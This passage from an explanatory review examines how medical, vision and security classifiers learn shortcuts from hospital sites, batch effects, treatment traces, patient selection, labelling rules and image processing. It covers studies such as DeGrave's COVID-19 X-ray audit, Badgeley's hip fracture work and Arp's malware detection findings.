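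The dissertation *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) includes a later version of the study, with internal AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 and external AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76. The networks' advantage over the chance level of 0.5 fell from about 0.49 to between 0.20 and 0.26, which is why DeGrave and colleagues say that half of the predictive performance disappeared. Using the Valencia dataset did not prevent shortcut learning. Its two sources shared a region and a research team, but they still differed in period and in the hospitals that contributed.

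The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. If the size of the networks had caused it, simpler models should have transferred better, but a small network and a logistic regression on fixed image features did not. The dissertation extends the comparison to ten architectures, some designed for COVID-19, with the same result. The meaning of the label might also have changed, since X-rays chosen for journal figures probably show clearer disease than X-rays of everyone with a positive swab. But the drop persisted when the researchers counted a Valencian X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

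They then altered the images directly, first by swapping the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's log-odds of COVID-19 (the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease) rose by 13.85 for the negative image and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. This multiplied the odds by about a million for the negative image and divided them by almost 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and few or none had as large an effect. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, and the log-odds rose by 6.57. These tests show that the markers and the patient's position could dominate a prediction, but they used too few images to show how often this happened.

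An external test can miss this kind of shortcut. The patients' position differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets, so a network could get some of its external AUC from position without recognising disease. DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If men have COVID-19 more often than women at both, sex would also keep working as a shortcut.

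A cue also helps at the new hospital only if it is associated with the same label there, and the beam direction was not. According to DeGrave, the beam passed from front to back in 40% of the NIH images and 26% of the images in the first COVID-19 collection. In the Valencia data, it did so in 4.7% of the negative images and 58.1% of the positive ones. A network that had learned from the first dataset to associate a front-to-back beam with health would have done worse in Valencia because of it.

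DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They reason that half of it disappeared at new hospitals and part of the rest relied on shortcuts that also worked there. This is plausible but imprecise, because an AUC can't be cleanly divided among separate cues and they did not measure how much those remaining shortcuts contributed. Their image-altering networks, which learned to make negative X-rays look positive, changed the lungs as well as the markers and borders, so the data also contained usable signs of disease.

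In a 2021 interview with Physics World, *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every participating institution supply both positive and negative cases. Janizek added that better data had helped far more than new architectures. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues tested ten published designs in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024). They trained the models on data closer to this ideal, with 20,515 X-ray exams from 25 British hospitals, including 8,337 positive exams. The models did adequately on British patients, including those at a separate hospital trust in Leeds, but poorly on 852 images from a hospital in Granada, Spain.

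More hospitals therefore helped only up to a point, although the Spanish test also differed in other ways. Its curators had picked and cropped the images by hand, used only one beam direction and required a positive swab within 24 hours of the X-ray, while the British data allowed several weeks. The British data may also have contained a confound, because Harkness and colleagues automatically labelled all X-rays from before 2019 as negative. Any visible change in equipment or image processing over time could then have helped to predict the label.

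### Tissue slides from many hospitals

In The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour samples, the site is harder to notice because many hospitals contribute to each cancer type. The archive holds more than 20,000 digital images of tissue on glass slides. Hospitals freeze the tissue or preserve it in formalin, stain it at different strengths, and scan it with different machines. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to recognise the hospital from slides of six cancer types. The AUC, averaged over the hospitals, ranged from 0.964 to 0.998.

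Differences between the hospitals' patients, rather than their laboratory methods, might explain how the networks identified the hospital, but a network given only clinical traits, such as age, ancestry and tumour stage, reached an average AUC of just 0.623. The researchers also simulated a separate site using 69 slides from one hospital, the University of Pittsburgh. They added an artificial staining fault to 23 of the slides, and a network identified the altered ones with an AUC of 1.00. Standard colour corrections lowered this to 0.934 at best. On the real slides, the AUC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.850 after every colour correction.

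To measure how much other predictions relied on the hospital, Howard and colleagues compared two kinds of cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the rest. The standard method spread each hospital's slides across three parts, so the network was tested on hospitals it had already seen. Their alternative, preserved-site cross-validation, kept all slides from a hospital in the same part. It resembles leave-one-site-out testing but holds out a group of hospitals at a time instead of one. An optimisation program grouped the hospitals so that the trait to be predicted was about equally common in all three parts.

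The researchers repeated the comparison for 58 combinations of a trait and a cancer type. Keeping hospitals apart lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 traits that the networks could predict under the standard method, 51 had a lower AUC under the new one, and 20 were no longer detectable. The results varied greatly with the trait:

| Trait and cancer type | Hospitals mixed | Hospitals kept apart |
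|---|---|---|
| Ancestry, breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry, colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mutation in the gene *RHOA*, head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Mucus-producing tumour, colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

For breast cancer, the networks' apparent ability to predict ancestry from tissue disappeared. Hospitals serve different populations, so a network that recognised the hospital could guess the patient's ancestry. Among the sites that contributed breast slides, only the University of Chicago had a majority of patients of African ancestry. Under the standard method, networks more often misclassified its patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry. This fits the explanation well, but the test included only three such patients.

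Predictions of traits that pathologists can see in the tissue were much less affected. Keeping hospitals apart made no difference to predictions of grade in head and neck tumours, and little to predictions of the two main types of breast cancer. Common mutations such as those in *TP53* also remained detectable in several cancers. A site signature therefore distorts predictions most when the intended signal is weak or absent, and some predictions from an image can still be valid even if the site can be identified from it.

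The drop in AUC under the new method does not always measure the size of the shortcut, because AUC can also fall when a rare mutation leaves few cases to test on or when a real biological association occurs at only one hospital. In colorectal cancer, fewer hospitals contributed and the program could not always balance the parts, which may explain the small drop for mucus-producing tumours.

A network's outputs can also identify the hospital a slide came from, even if the network was never trained to recognise it. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) used a simple classifier to predict the institution from the outputs of two existing networks, on 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions in the same archive. The classifier was right for 70% of slides with a network trained on everyday photographs, and for over 86% with one trained to recognise cancer types in the archive. The second network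 had learned more about tissue, but its outputs also contained more information about the hospital. This matters for the pathology encoders that researchers now train on far larger collections.

### Batches in the laboratory

Biologists encountered the same problem in laboratory measurements long before it appeared in these image networks. A batch effect is a systematic difference between groups of samples processed at different times, in different places or on different machines. If the sick patients' samples go through the machine in one batch and the healthy patients' in another, the batch predicts the diagnosis.

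In 2002 *The Lancet* published a blood test for ovarian cancer from a programme of the US National Cancer Institute and the Food and Drug Administration. The test used mass spectrometry, which sorts molecules by their mass-to-charge ratio and records the signal strength at each ratio. An algorithm looked for a pattern that separated women with cancer from healthy women. The reported sensitivity and specificity were close to 100%, even for early cancers. According to the review *Advances in Proteomic Technologies and Its Contribution to the Field of Cancer*, the result received wide media coverage, but reports of flaws in the method followed.

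The programme put its data and two further datasets online, so other scientists could reanalyse them. In the third dataset, two groups independently found that the signals at just two ratios, 2.79 and 245.2, separated all the cancers from all the controls. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) explain why this was suspicious in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*. Even a single amino acid is far heavier than 2.79, so the machine should have recorded only noise there. Noise that differs between cancers and controls suggests that the laboratory handled the two groups differently, which would probably affect the other measurements too.

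The test's developers objected that the low ratios might reflect real biology that nobody yet understood. They also said that they had mixed the cases and controls at random, which would rule out a batch effect. Baggerly and colleagues replied that the programme's website by then described these samples as not randomised. In their view, the difference could come from biology or from processing, and nobody could determine which from the data.

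The developers had a better argument in another team's result, an apparently successful test on new patients. That team had chosen 18 ratios on the second dataset and used them to separate cancers from controls perfectly in the third. But Baggerly and colleagues found that 18 ratios picked at random separated the third dataset almost as well. At 13 of the 18 chosen ratios, the signal was also stronger in cancers in one dataset and stronger in controls in the other, which should not happen with a biological marker of cancer.

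For a follow-up on a more precise instrument, the laboratory had run all the controls before all the cancers. The machine then broke down partway through the cancers and distorted the later measurements. The developers answered that they had planned this order and had never claimed to randomise these samples. Even with a planned order, however, any drift in the machine would have coincided with the diagnosis. Baggerly and colleagues blamed the experimental design, not the technology, which could still work if laboratories randomised their samples. *Development of a Multiprotein Classifier* (2022) describes a later ovarian cancer test whose makers randomly assigned blood samples to laboratory plates, while balancing the plates by institution, diagnosis, cancer subtype and age.

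### Adding cancers from elsewhere

Researchers are still strongly tempted to take positive cases from another source when disease is rare. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) examined breast screening in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, where only 149 of 5,997 exams were suspicious. They added abnormal cases from two public collections, one of scanned American films and one of digital images from China, while all the normal cases still came from Newfoundland and Labrador. Their classifier was a linear layer on top of Mammo-CLIP, an encoder already trained on mammograms, which they left unchanged.

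On a fixed set of Newfoundland exams, the classifier had an AUC of 0.737 when trained without the extra cases. The AUC fell to 0.644 when the Chinese cases were added, 0.640 with the American ones and 0.620 with both. At a fixed threshold, the share of suspicious images that the classifier caught fell from 66% to between 53% and 55%. The researchers had cropped every image to the breast, removed labels and markers, and rescaled the brightness in the same way. Even so, when they retrained the linear layer to identify which collection an image came from, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.9998.

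The source collection could therefore be identified from an image, and every outside image was abnormal, so a classifier could use the source as a shortcut. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues infer that the classifier shifted towards detecting the source, but their mixed tests count against this. On normal exams from Newfoundland combined with abnormal exams from Newfoundland and outside, the AUC was only 0.648 to 0.653. A classifier that treated an outside style as a sign of cancer should have ranked nearly all the outside cases above the normal exams, and the AUC should have been high unless those cases were a small part of the test.

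Other explanations fit the fall at least as well. The public collections contain mostly obvious, biopsied lesions, while suspicious findings in screening are often subtle, so the added cases may have trained the classifier to detect the wrong kind of abnormality. They may also have displaced local cases during training, because each batch contained a fixed 20 positive images out of 80. With more than a thousand outside cases in the pool, few of those 20 would have come from Newfoundland if the program drew them evenly. A test with normal exams from the outside hospitals could separate these explanations, but neither public collection contains any.

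## What confounds come with the task itself?

A developer who took every X-ray from one hospital and one scanner would remove the source of the image as a cue. The chest drain would remain, because doctors everywhere insert drains into patients with collapsed lungs. Cues like this come from ordinary medical care, and they can come to accompany a label in several ways:

| Route | How the cue comes to accompany the label | Example |
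|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Doctors act on a diagnosis or a suspicion, and the action leaves a trace in the image | Chest drain, surgical ink |
| Urgency | Staff handle suspected cases faster or on other machines | Priority order, portable X-ray |
| Selection for testing | People with symptoms get tested, while most infected people without symptoms do not | Cough in a recording |
| Patient traits | The condition is more common in some people | Age, body weight |
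| Related diseases | Two conditions or mutations tend to occur together | A second mutation that changes the tissue |
| Labelling rules | The labels capture some findings more reliably than others | Metal implants in "abnormal" X-rays |

### Traces of treatment

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the effect of the drain by reviewing the mistakes of an existing network, which had been trained on the NIH's X-rays to detect 14 chest conditions. A radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, and then recorded whether each collapsed lung in the test set had one. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall AUC of 0.87 was close to the published result for this kind of network, so it did not reveal the problem.

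These three figures are not exactly consistent. Because 80% of cases had a drain, the overall AUC would be about 0.91, the weighted average of the other two, if every comparison used the same negative images. The comparisons therefore probably used different negatives, and the gap of 0.17 is approximate.

A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and treated, whereas an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. The network therefore did worst on the patients for whom an alert would be most useful. Zech and colleagues had warned that in an emergency department, such a network might miss a collapsed lung because the patient had no drain yet. They added that a shortcut based on common medical practice may work well at other hospitals and still have little clinical use. An external test can fail to reveal the shortcut because other hospitals follow the same practice, just as it could fail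 to reveal reliance on the patient's position in the COVID-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues.

Doctors are more likely to drain a large collapse, which may also be easier to see, so a difference in AUC does not prove that the network relied on the drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives more direct evidence from two collections of chest X-rays. The classifiers gave a higher probability of collapse to images with drains, in both men and women. This happened even when the label was negative, and the size of a collapse cannot explain a higher score when there is no collapse.

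Treated patients still complicate tests of newer models. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines models that take both images and text, and cautions that some positive labels in the NIH data belong to X-rays taken after treatment. The paper repeats its main test on another collection, in which a radiologist outlined every collapse. The outlines confirm that the collapse is visible, but the X-rays may still show a drain.

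Surgical ink reaches the image before treatment. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious spot with gentian violet, a purple dye, before they cut it out. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested how this ink affected a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. Its makers had trained it on more than 120,000 magnified skin images. The researchers photographed 130 spots, comprising 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, without ink and then with it. They also cropped the images by hand to remove the ink. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

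| Image | Melanomas caught, of 23 | Moles wrongly flagged, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped to remove the ink | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

This is stronger evidence than the comparison of drained and undrained lungs, because each spot served as its own control. Adding ink more than tripled the false alarms, but the AUC fell by only 0.047 because the ink raised the scores of both moles and melanomas and left much of their order intact. In a clinic that marked only some spots, a marked mole could more easily score higher than an unmarked melanoma, so the AUC might fall further.

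Winkler and colleagues suggest that the effect may have arisen because ink was more common on melanomas in the training images. The cropped images produced fewer false alarms than the images that never had ink, so other features of the surrounding skin, or the size of the spot within the frame, may also have affected the scores.

### The urgency of the order

Staff also act on a suspected diagnosis before anyone confirms it, and may mark an X-ray order as a priority or use a portable machine. Zech and colleagues pointed out that a pneumonia classifier could learn to give every portable X-ray a higher score. Agniel and colleagues studied laboratory tests associated with patients' risk of death and found that, for 68% of the tests, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did.

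Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, measured how much such information an X-ray contains. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients in the Mount Sinai health system, and 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. They also recorded five patient traits (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 features of the hospital process, such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order.

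A network could predict each of the 20 variables from the image better than chance. Its AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for the scanner's manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the X-ray was ordered as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture itself. A classifier given only the process variables known when the X-ray was taken predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

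To find out what the image classifier relied on, the researchers built smaller test sets around the 207 fracture images in the full test set. They paired each one with the most similar image without a fracture, judging similarity by a growing list of variables. A cue that is equally common in images with and without fractures no longer helps the classifier tell them apart.

| Test set | Fracture AUC |
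|---|---|
| Full test set | 0.78 |
| Non-fracture images chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient traits | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital process | 0.52 |

The 95% interval for the last figure runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the classifier was no better than chance. Matching on age and sex, the usual precaution, would have missed the problem. Matching on pain and falls also made fracture about equally likely on the two most-used scanners, as one would expect if staff sent patients with different symptoms to different scanners. The scanner is a site-level cue, with the room as the site, but it predicted fracture at least partly because of how staff sorted the patients.

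Badgeley and colleagues conclude that their classifier detected fractures only indirectly, through variables associated with them. Their design made this likely. They shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, then reduced the network's 2,048 outputs to the ten combinations that varied most between images. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten. A thin crack in a bone changes few pixels, so it could easily have been lost in this reduction, and the training set had only 572 fracture images. The experiment shows that traces of the patient and the hospital process are enough for an AUC of 0.78, but it provides little evidence about classifiers designed to preserve the fracture.

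The researchers also tested such a classifier. Gale and colleagues had built it from X-rays taken in emergency departments in Australia, and had reported an AUC of 0.994. With non-fracture images chosen at random, its AUC was 0.99, and after matching on all the available variables it was still 0.99, with a 95% interval of 0.98 to 1.0. The two classifiers differed in many ways:

| | Mount Sinai | Australia |
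|---|---|---|
| Patients | Emergency, inpatient and outpatient | Emergency only |
| Images with a fracture | 3% | 12% |
| Source of the labels | Software reading clinical notes | Partly checked by hand |
| Input to the classifier | Whole X-ray, 299 × 299 pixels | Hip joint only, 1,024 × 1,024 pixels |
| AUC, random comparison | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| AUC, fully matched | 0.52 | 0.99 |

Gale and colleagues also had about twice as many training images. Badgeley and colleagues credit both the data and the modelling strategy, and nobody can tell which difference mattered most because everything changed at once. Cropping to the joint would have removed markers at the edge of the image, and the higher resolution would have preserved small cracks.

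The Australian data had fewer variables to match on, so the second test was less strict. However, an unmatched cue would have to identify fractures almost perfectly to produce an AUC of 0.99 on its own, and none of the cues at Mount Sinai came close to that. This classifier therefore probably did detect fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that it caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

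Even a classifier that relies on true information about the patient can mislead a doctor who already has that information. If a doctor knows that a patient is 85, and a network returns a high score partly because the X-ray shows signs of age, the doctor may count the patient's age twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, but a doctor who does not know what the score depends on cannot correct for it.

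### Who gets tested

By July 2022, researchers had published 93 papers on detecting COVID-19 from recordings of coughs, breathing or speech, and 44 of them reported scores above 0.90. For *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) collected a larger dataset to check whether infection had a recognisable sound. Between March 2021 and March 2022, 67,842 volunteers in the UK recorded a spoken sentence, coughs and an outward breath. All had a laboratory test result, and 23,514 were infected. The best classifier used the spoken sentence and had an AUC of 0.846 on a random held-out set.

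Many of the volunteers came from the national testing service, where most people had taken a test because they felt ill, so only about 4% of the infected participants had no symptoms. Coppock and colleagues put that share at 35% in the general population. This selection strengthened the correlation between symptoms and infection, which was 0.66 among the participants and 0.15 in an illustrative general population with 2% infected.

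The formula for the hospital-only AUC also works for symptoms. About 96.3% of infected participants had symptoms, as did 26.8% of the uninfected. Without using any recordings, a rule that treats everyone with symptoms as infected has an AUC of (1 + 0.963 − 0.268)/2, or about 0.85, and the audio classifier did no better.

Two equal AUCs could still come from different cues, so Coppock and colleagues matched 907 infected participants with 907 uninfected ones on age, gender and reported symptoms. The AUC on this set fell to 0.619. They also trained a classifier on matched participants to see whether it would learn a sound of infection once symptoms no longer predicted the label. Its AUC on the same test set was 0.635. Matching cut the training set from 25,897 people to 5,198, which may have limited the gain, but a strong acoustic signal should still have produced a larger one.

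Tests on new kinds of participants did not reveal the confound. The AUC was 0.800 on a test set that included demographic groups absent from training, and 0.818 on recordings made after 29 November 2021, later than any used in training. People in both test sets had entered the study through the same selection process as the training participants, so symptoms still predicted infection well. When the researchers applied the same matching to the later recordings, the AUC was 0.621.

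Part of the remaining AUC of 0.62 may also come from confounds, such as background noise or symptoms that people did not report. To test this, the researchers replaced each infected participant's sound features with those of the most similar uninfected participant. If only infection had distinguished the groups, the AUC should have dropped to 0.50. For a simpler classifier, it fell from 0.60 to 0.55, which suggests that something else still separated the groups.

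Although COVID-19 causes coughing, a cough can be a confound, depending on the signal the classifier is meant to detect. Coppock and colleagues were looking for a sound that people could not report themselves, because a questionnaire collects symptoms more cheaply than a recording does. They compared questionnaire data with recordings on a test set that imitated the general population, with symptoms in 65% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected. A classifier given symptoms, age and gender had an AUC of 0.757, the audio classifier 0.733, and a combination of both 0.787. Adding the recordings therefore improved the AUC, but when the researchers weighed infections prevented against unnecessary isolation, the combination was not consistently better than symptoms alone.

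An earlier dataset by Han and colleagues fits the same pattern. In that dataset, 84% of infected people and 49% of uninfected people had symptoms, so predicting infection from the presence of symptoms alone gives an AUC of 0.675 by the formula. On the test set, two audio classifiers reached AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68 from coughs, while a classifier given the details of the symptoms reached 0.81.

### Traits and diseases that occur together

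Many traits are associated with disease for biological reasons. Hip fractures, for example, are more common in people who are older or have a low body weight. A team at Harvard Medical School found that classifiers could extract patients' age and race from tissue slides, where pathologists do not expect to see either. According to SciTechDaily's *What AI Learned From Cancer Slides Shocked Researchers* (2025), the team tested four pathology models on slides from 20 types of cancer. Accuracy differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. The models had more difficulty distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American patients and in men, for instance.

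Kun-Hsing Yu, the senior author, attributes the errors to models that detect demographic traits and then rely on patterns linked to them. Unequal accuracy alone would be weak evidence for this, since a model may also do worse on a group because it trained on fewer slides from that group. The slides also came from many institutions, so some apparent demographic cues may be site cues, as in the ancestry predictions that Howard and colleagues tested.

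Diseases and mutations also occur together. Some cancer drugs work only if the tumour has a particular biomarker, such as a mutation in the gene *BRAF*, and researchers hope to predict these biomarkers from ordinary slides instead of running a molecular test. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) found strong dependencies in the datasets used for this, both among biomarkers and between biomarkers and other features of the tumour. A classifier trained on such data cannot isolate the effect of one biomarker.

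*BRAF* mutations, for example, often accompany microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. A classifier can learn the appearance of tumours with this instability and use that appearance to predict the mutation. Suppose 60% of tumours with the mutation are unstable, as are 10% of those without it. A classifier that detects only the instability then has an AUC of (1 + 0.6 − 0.1)/2 = 0.75. Among unstable tumours alone, it gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.50.

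Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk “Shortcut Learning”* reports that the researchers made this kind of comparison on more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. Accuracy fell substantially when they looked only at unstable tumours or only at high-grade breast cancers. For certain biomarkers, the classifiers scored just over 80%, while predictions from tumour grade alone scored about 75%. Grade describes how abnormal the cancer looks under the microscope, and pathologists already record it.

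The fall in performance within a single grade has more than one possible explanation. If a mutation makes a tumour look more abnormal, grade is partly an effect of the mutation, so comparing tumours of equal grade removes some of the real signal along with the confound. This matters less for a hospital deciding whether to use the classifier, because its pathologists already have the grade and need to know what the classifier adds. Dawood and colleagues conclude that current classifiers cannot replace molecular tests but can, if used with caution, help decide which patients to test first.

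Keeping hospitals apart, as Howard and colleagues propose, would not reliably expose this problem, because two biologically linked biomarkers tend to occur together at every hospital.

### What the labels record

Labelling rules can create a confound even when the images are unremarkable. At Mount Sinai, Badgeley and colleagues used software to extract fracture labels from radiologists' notes. If a note reported a fracture, they labelled every image from that examination positive, and if it mentioned none, they labelled them all negative. But the radiologist had several images and knew the patient's history, so the fracture may not have been visible in each image. When it was not, a classifier could match the label only by using something else, such as signs of the patient's age or the scanner. With such labels, using confounds improves a classifier's score in both training and the internal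 test.

Radiologists also leave out findings that they consider unimportant. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined this in MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays with only two labels, "normal" and "abnormal". A radiologist had reviewed some of its images and recorded what they showed. The label was "abnormal" for 85% of the images with metal hardware, such as plates and screws, but for only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease, a common form of wear.

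A network trained on the two labels had an overall AUC of 0.91. It reached 0.98 on images with hardware, even though these were relatively rare, and 0.76 on images with degenerative disease. The labels explain only part of this difference, because metal is bright and has sharp edges, while joint wear can be subtle. But a classifier that correctly flagged every worn joint would have been marked wrong on 40% of them, and neither more training on these labels nor an internal test against them would have favoured it.

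## Does the same thing happen outside medicine?

Researchers in other fields also pool data from several sources and use whatever labels are easy to get, so they meet both kinds of confound. In computer vision, the evidence of source confounds goes back to a game called Name That Dataset, described in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011). Torralba and Efros trained a simple linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 popular collections to name the collection an image came from. It was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing.

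Some of this success was unsurprising, since some collections held street scenes and others single objects. But when the researchers repeated the test using only cars cropped from the images of five collections, the classifier was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars still differed between collections. Caltech-101 mostly showed them from the side, for example, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

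Torralba and Efros also trained classifiers to find images that contain cars. The average score was 53.4% on the collection that supplied the training images and 27.5% on the others. This comparison is not quite fair, because some collections are harder than others. A classifier for people trained on ImageNet scored higher on the other collections (33.9%) than on ImageNet (20.7%), because people were easy to find in two of the others. A fairer comparison keeps the test collection fixed and varies the training collection. On all six test collections, for both cars and people, the classifier trained on the same collection scored higher than the average of the five trained on other collections.

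In another experiment, the researchers kept each collection's own images of the object but took the images without it from all six collections. Performance fell by about 20% for three of the collections. The classifiers for those three had partly learned to tell a car from the particular non-car images in their own collection.

### Newer and larger collections

Collections have since become much larger and more varied, but networks can still easily tell them apart. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) used three of them: YFCC, from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, which pairs web images with text; and DataComp, from a general crawl of the web. A standard network trained on a million images from each correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images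 for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. A network with only about 7,000 adjustable numbers reached 72.4% on the same three collections, and the standard network reached 69.2% with six.

As a control, Liu and He randomly divided a single collection into three "datasets". A network could memorise which dataset each image belonged to if there were few enough images, but it did no better than chance on new ones. The high accuracy in the real test therefore comes from differences between the collections.

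The nature of those differences is disputed. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, removed different kinds of information from the images and trained a new classifier each time:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Fine detail and texture only | 79.2% |
| Outlines of the objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
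| A paragraph describing the image, written by an AI model | 66.1% |
| A one-sentence description | 63.8% |
| The average colour of the image | 48.5% |

A written description leaves out almost everything about how a file was stored or compressed, so these results suggest that the collections differ in what their images show. Zeng and colleagues found that YFCC has many outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp has many digital graphics.

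Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the classifiers mostly detect the original size of the images. Developers resize every image to the fixed size a network takes, which leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. The researchers generated meaningless textures and gave them to three networks trained on the three collections. Of 1,000 textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, which is more typical of CC, they assigned about half to CC. The researchers then blurred the traces in real images by shrinking each image to half the usual width and height and enlarging it again. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%.

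These experiments show that the networks used image size. But even after the second resizing, which also destroyed some real detail, accuracy was about twice chance. The claim that the collections barely differ in content rests on another experiment, in which Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted the images into three groups by content without using the collections' names. The groups matched the collections for only 47% of images.

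That result is weaker than it looks, because sorting of this kind finds the most prominent groups, which for photographs may be things like animals, buildings and people. If every collection contains all of these in different proportions, the groups will not match the collections even though their content differs. A linear classifier trained on the same content features reached 66.9%, close to the figures for written descriptions. The collections therefore seem to differ in both content and processing. Either difference could become a shortcut if one collection supplied most of the positive cases, but better preprocessing could remove only the differences in processing.

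### Models that match images to text

Image processing also leaves traces in models that nobody trained to detect it. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 image encoders by probing, which means training a linear classifier on the outputs of each unchanged encoder. Encoders that had learned to match images with text, such as CLIP, retained the most information about processing. Using outputs from the best of these, the classifier identified with over 80% accuracy how strongly an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized. Chance accuracy was 17% for compression, which had six levels, and 33% for sharpening and resizing.

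To find out whether the traces affect recognition, the researchers labelled each test image according to the most similar training images. Accuracy hardly changed when compression levels were mixed at random. It fell when the training images with the wrong label shared the test image's compression level and those with the right label did not, and for some encoders it fell a lot. Accuracy rose when this arrangement was reversed. The effect of compression therefore depended on which label it was associated with, as with any other confound.

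Ramos and colleagues concede that this arrangement is extreme, since they built a separate training set for every test image. A classifier that labels images by similarity also has no chance to learn that compression is irrelevant. In a second experiment, closer to ordinary use, they photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used one photograph to search for the other. An encoder that otherwise found the match almost every time could find it less than 85% of the time when the non-matching photographs came from the same type of camera as the query. Encoders trained on images alone were less affected, perhaps because their training distorts the images more heavily.

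### Malware and test networks

Security researchers can find malicious software more easily in some places than in others. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examines AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources. About 80% of the apps come from Google's official store, but among apps that at least ten virus scanners flag, about 70% come from Chinese app markets. A researcher who samples without regard to source will therefore get mostly Google apps as harmless examples and mostly Chinese-market apps as malware.

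To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious ones, first from two Chinese markets and then from Google's store. They trained and tested a linear classifier on each combination, using the features of two published detectors, Drebin and Opseqs:

| Features | Source of the malware | Accuracy | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Chinese markets | 99.4% | 96.4% |
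| Drebin | Google's store | 98.0% | 84.6% |
| Opseqs | Chinese markets | 97.2% | 88.3% |
| Opseqs | Google's store | 94.8% | 73.4% |

Accuracy barely reflects the problem, because a classifier that labeled every app harmless would score 90.9%. With the Drebin features, the number of malicious apps missed rose from 36 to 154 per thousand.

Malware in Google's store had to get past Google's own checks, so it may be harder to recognise with any set of features, which could explain part of the fall. More direct evidence of a shortcut is that the address play.google.com, which identifies the store but not what the app does, was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. As in the early COVID-19 projects, each class had its own source, and the classifier learned to recognise the source.

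Windows malware detectors may also rely on shortcuts. In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each byte of a program contributed to the output of two neural networks. In harmless programs, between 26% and 41% of the contribution came from padding, the unused bytes that a compiler leaves between sections of the file. In malware, the share was about 10%. The test covered only 420 programs, and all the harmless ones came from a single Windows 11 installation, so the difference may partly reflect how Microsoft builds its own software. Padding can also be relevant to detection, since malware authors can use these gaps.

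In traffic recorded on a laboratory network, packet counts alone can also reveal an attack. Arp and colleagues examined 119 minutes of traffic among three computers and nine household devices, during which the Mirai malware infected the network. They compared Kitsune, a detector made of several neural networks, with a rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows and raised an alarm when the count was unusually high or low. Kitsune computes 115 features for each packet. With false alarms limited to one in a thousand, the counting rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%.

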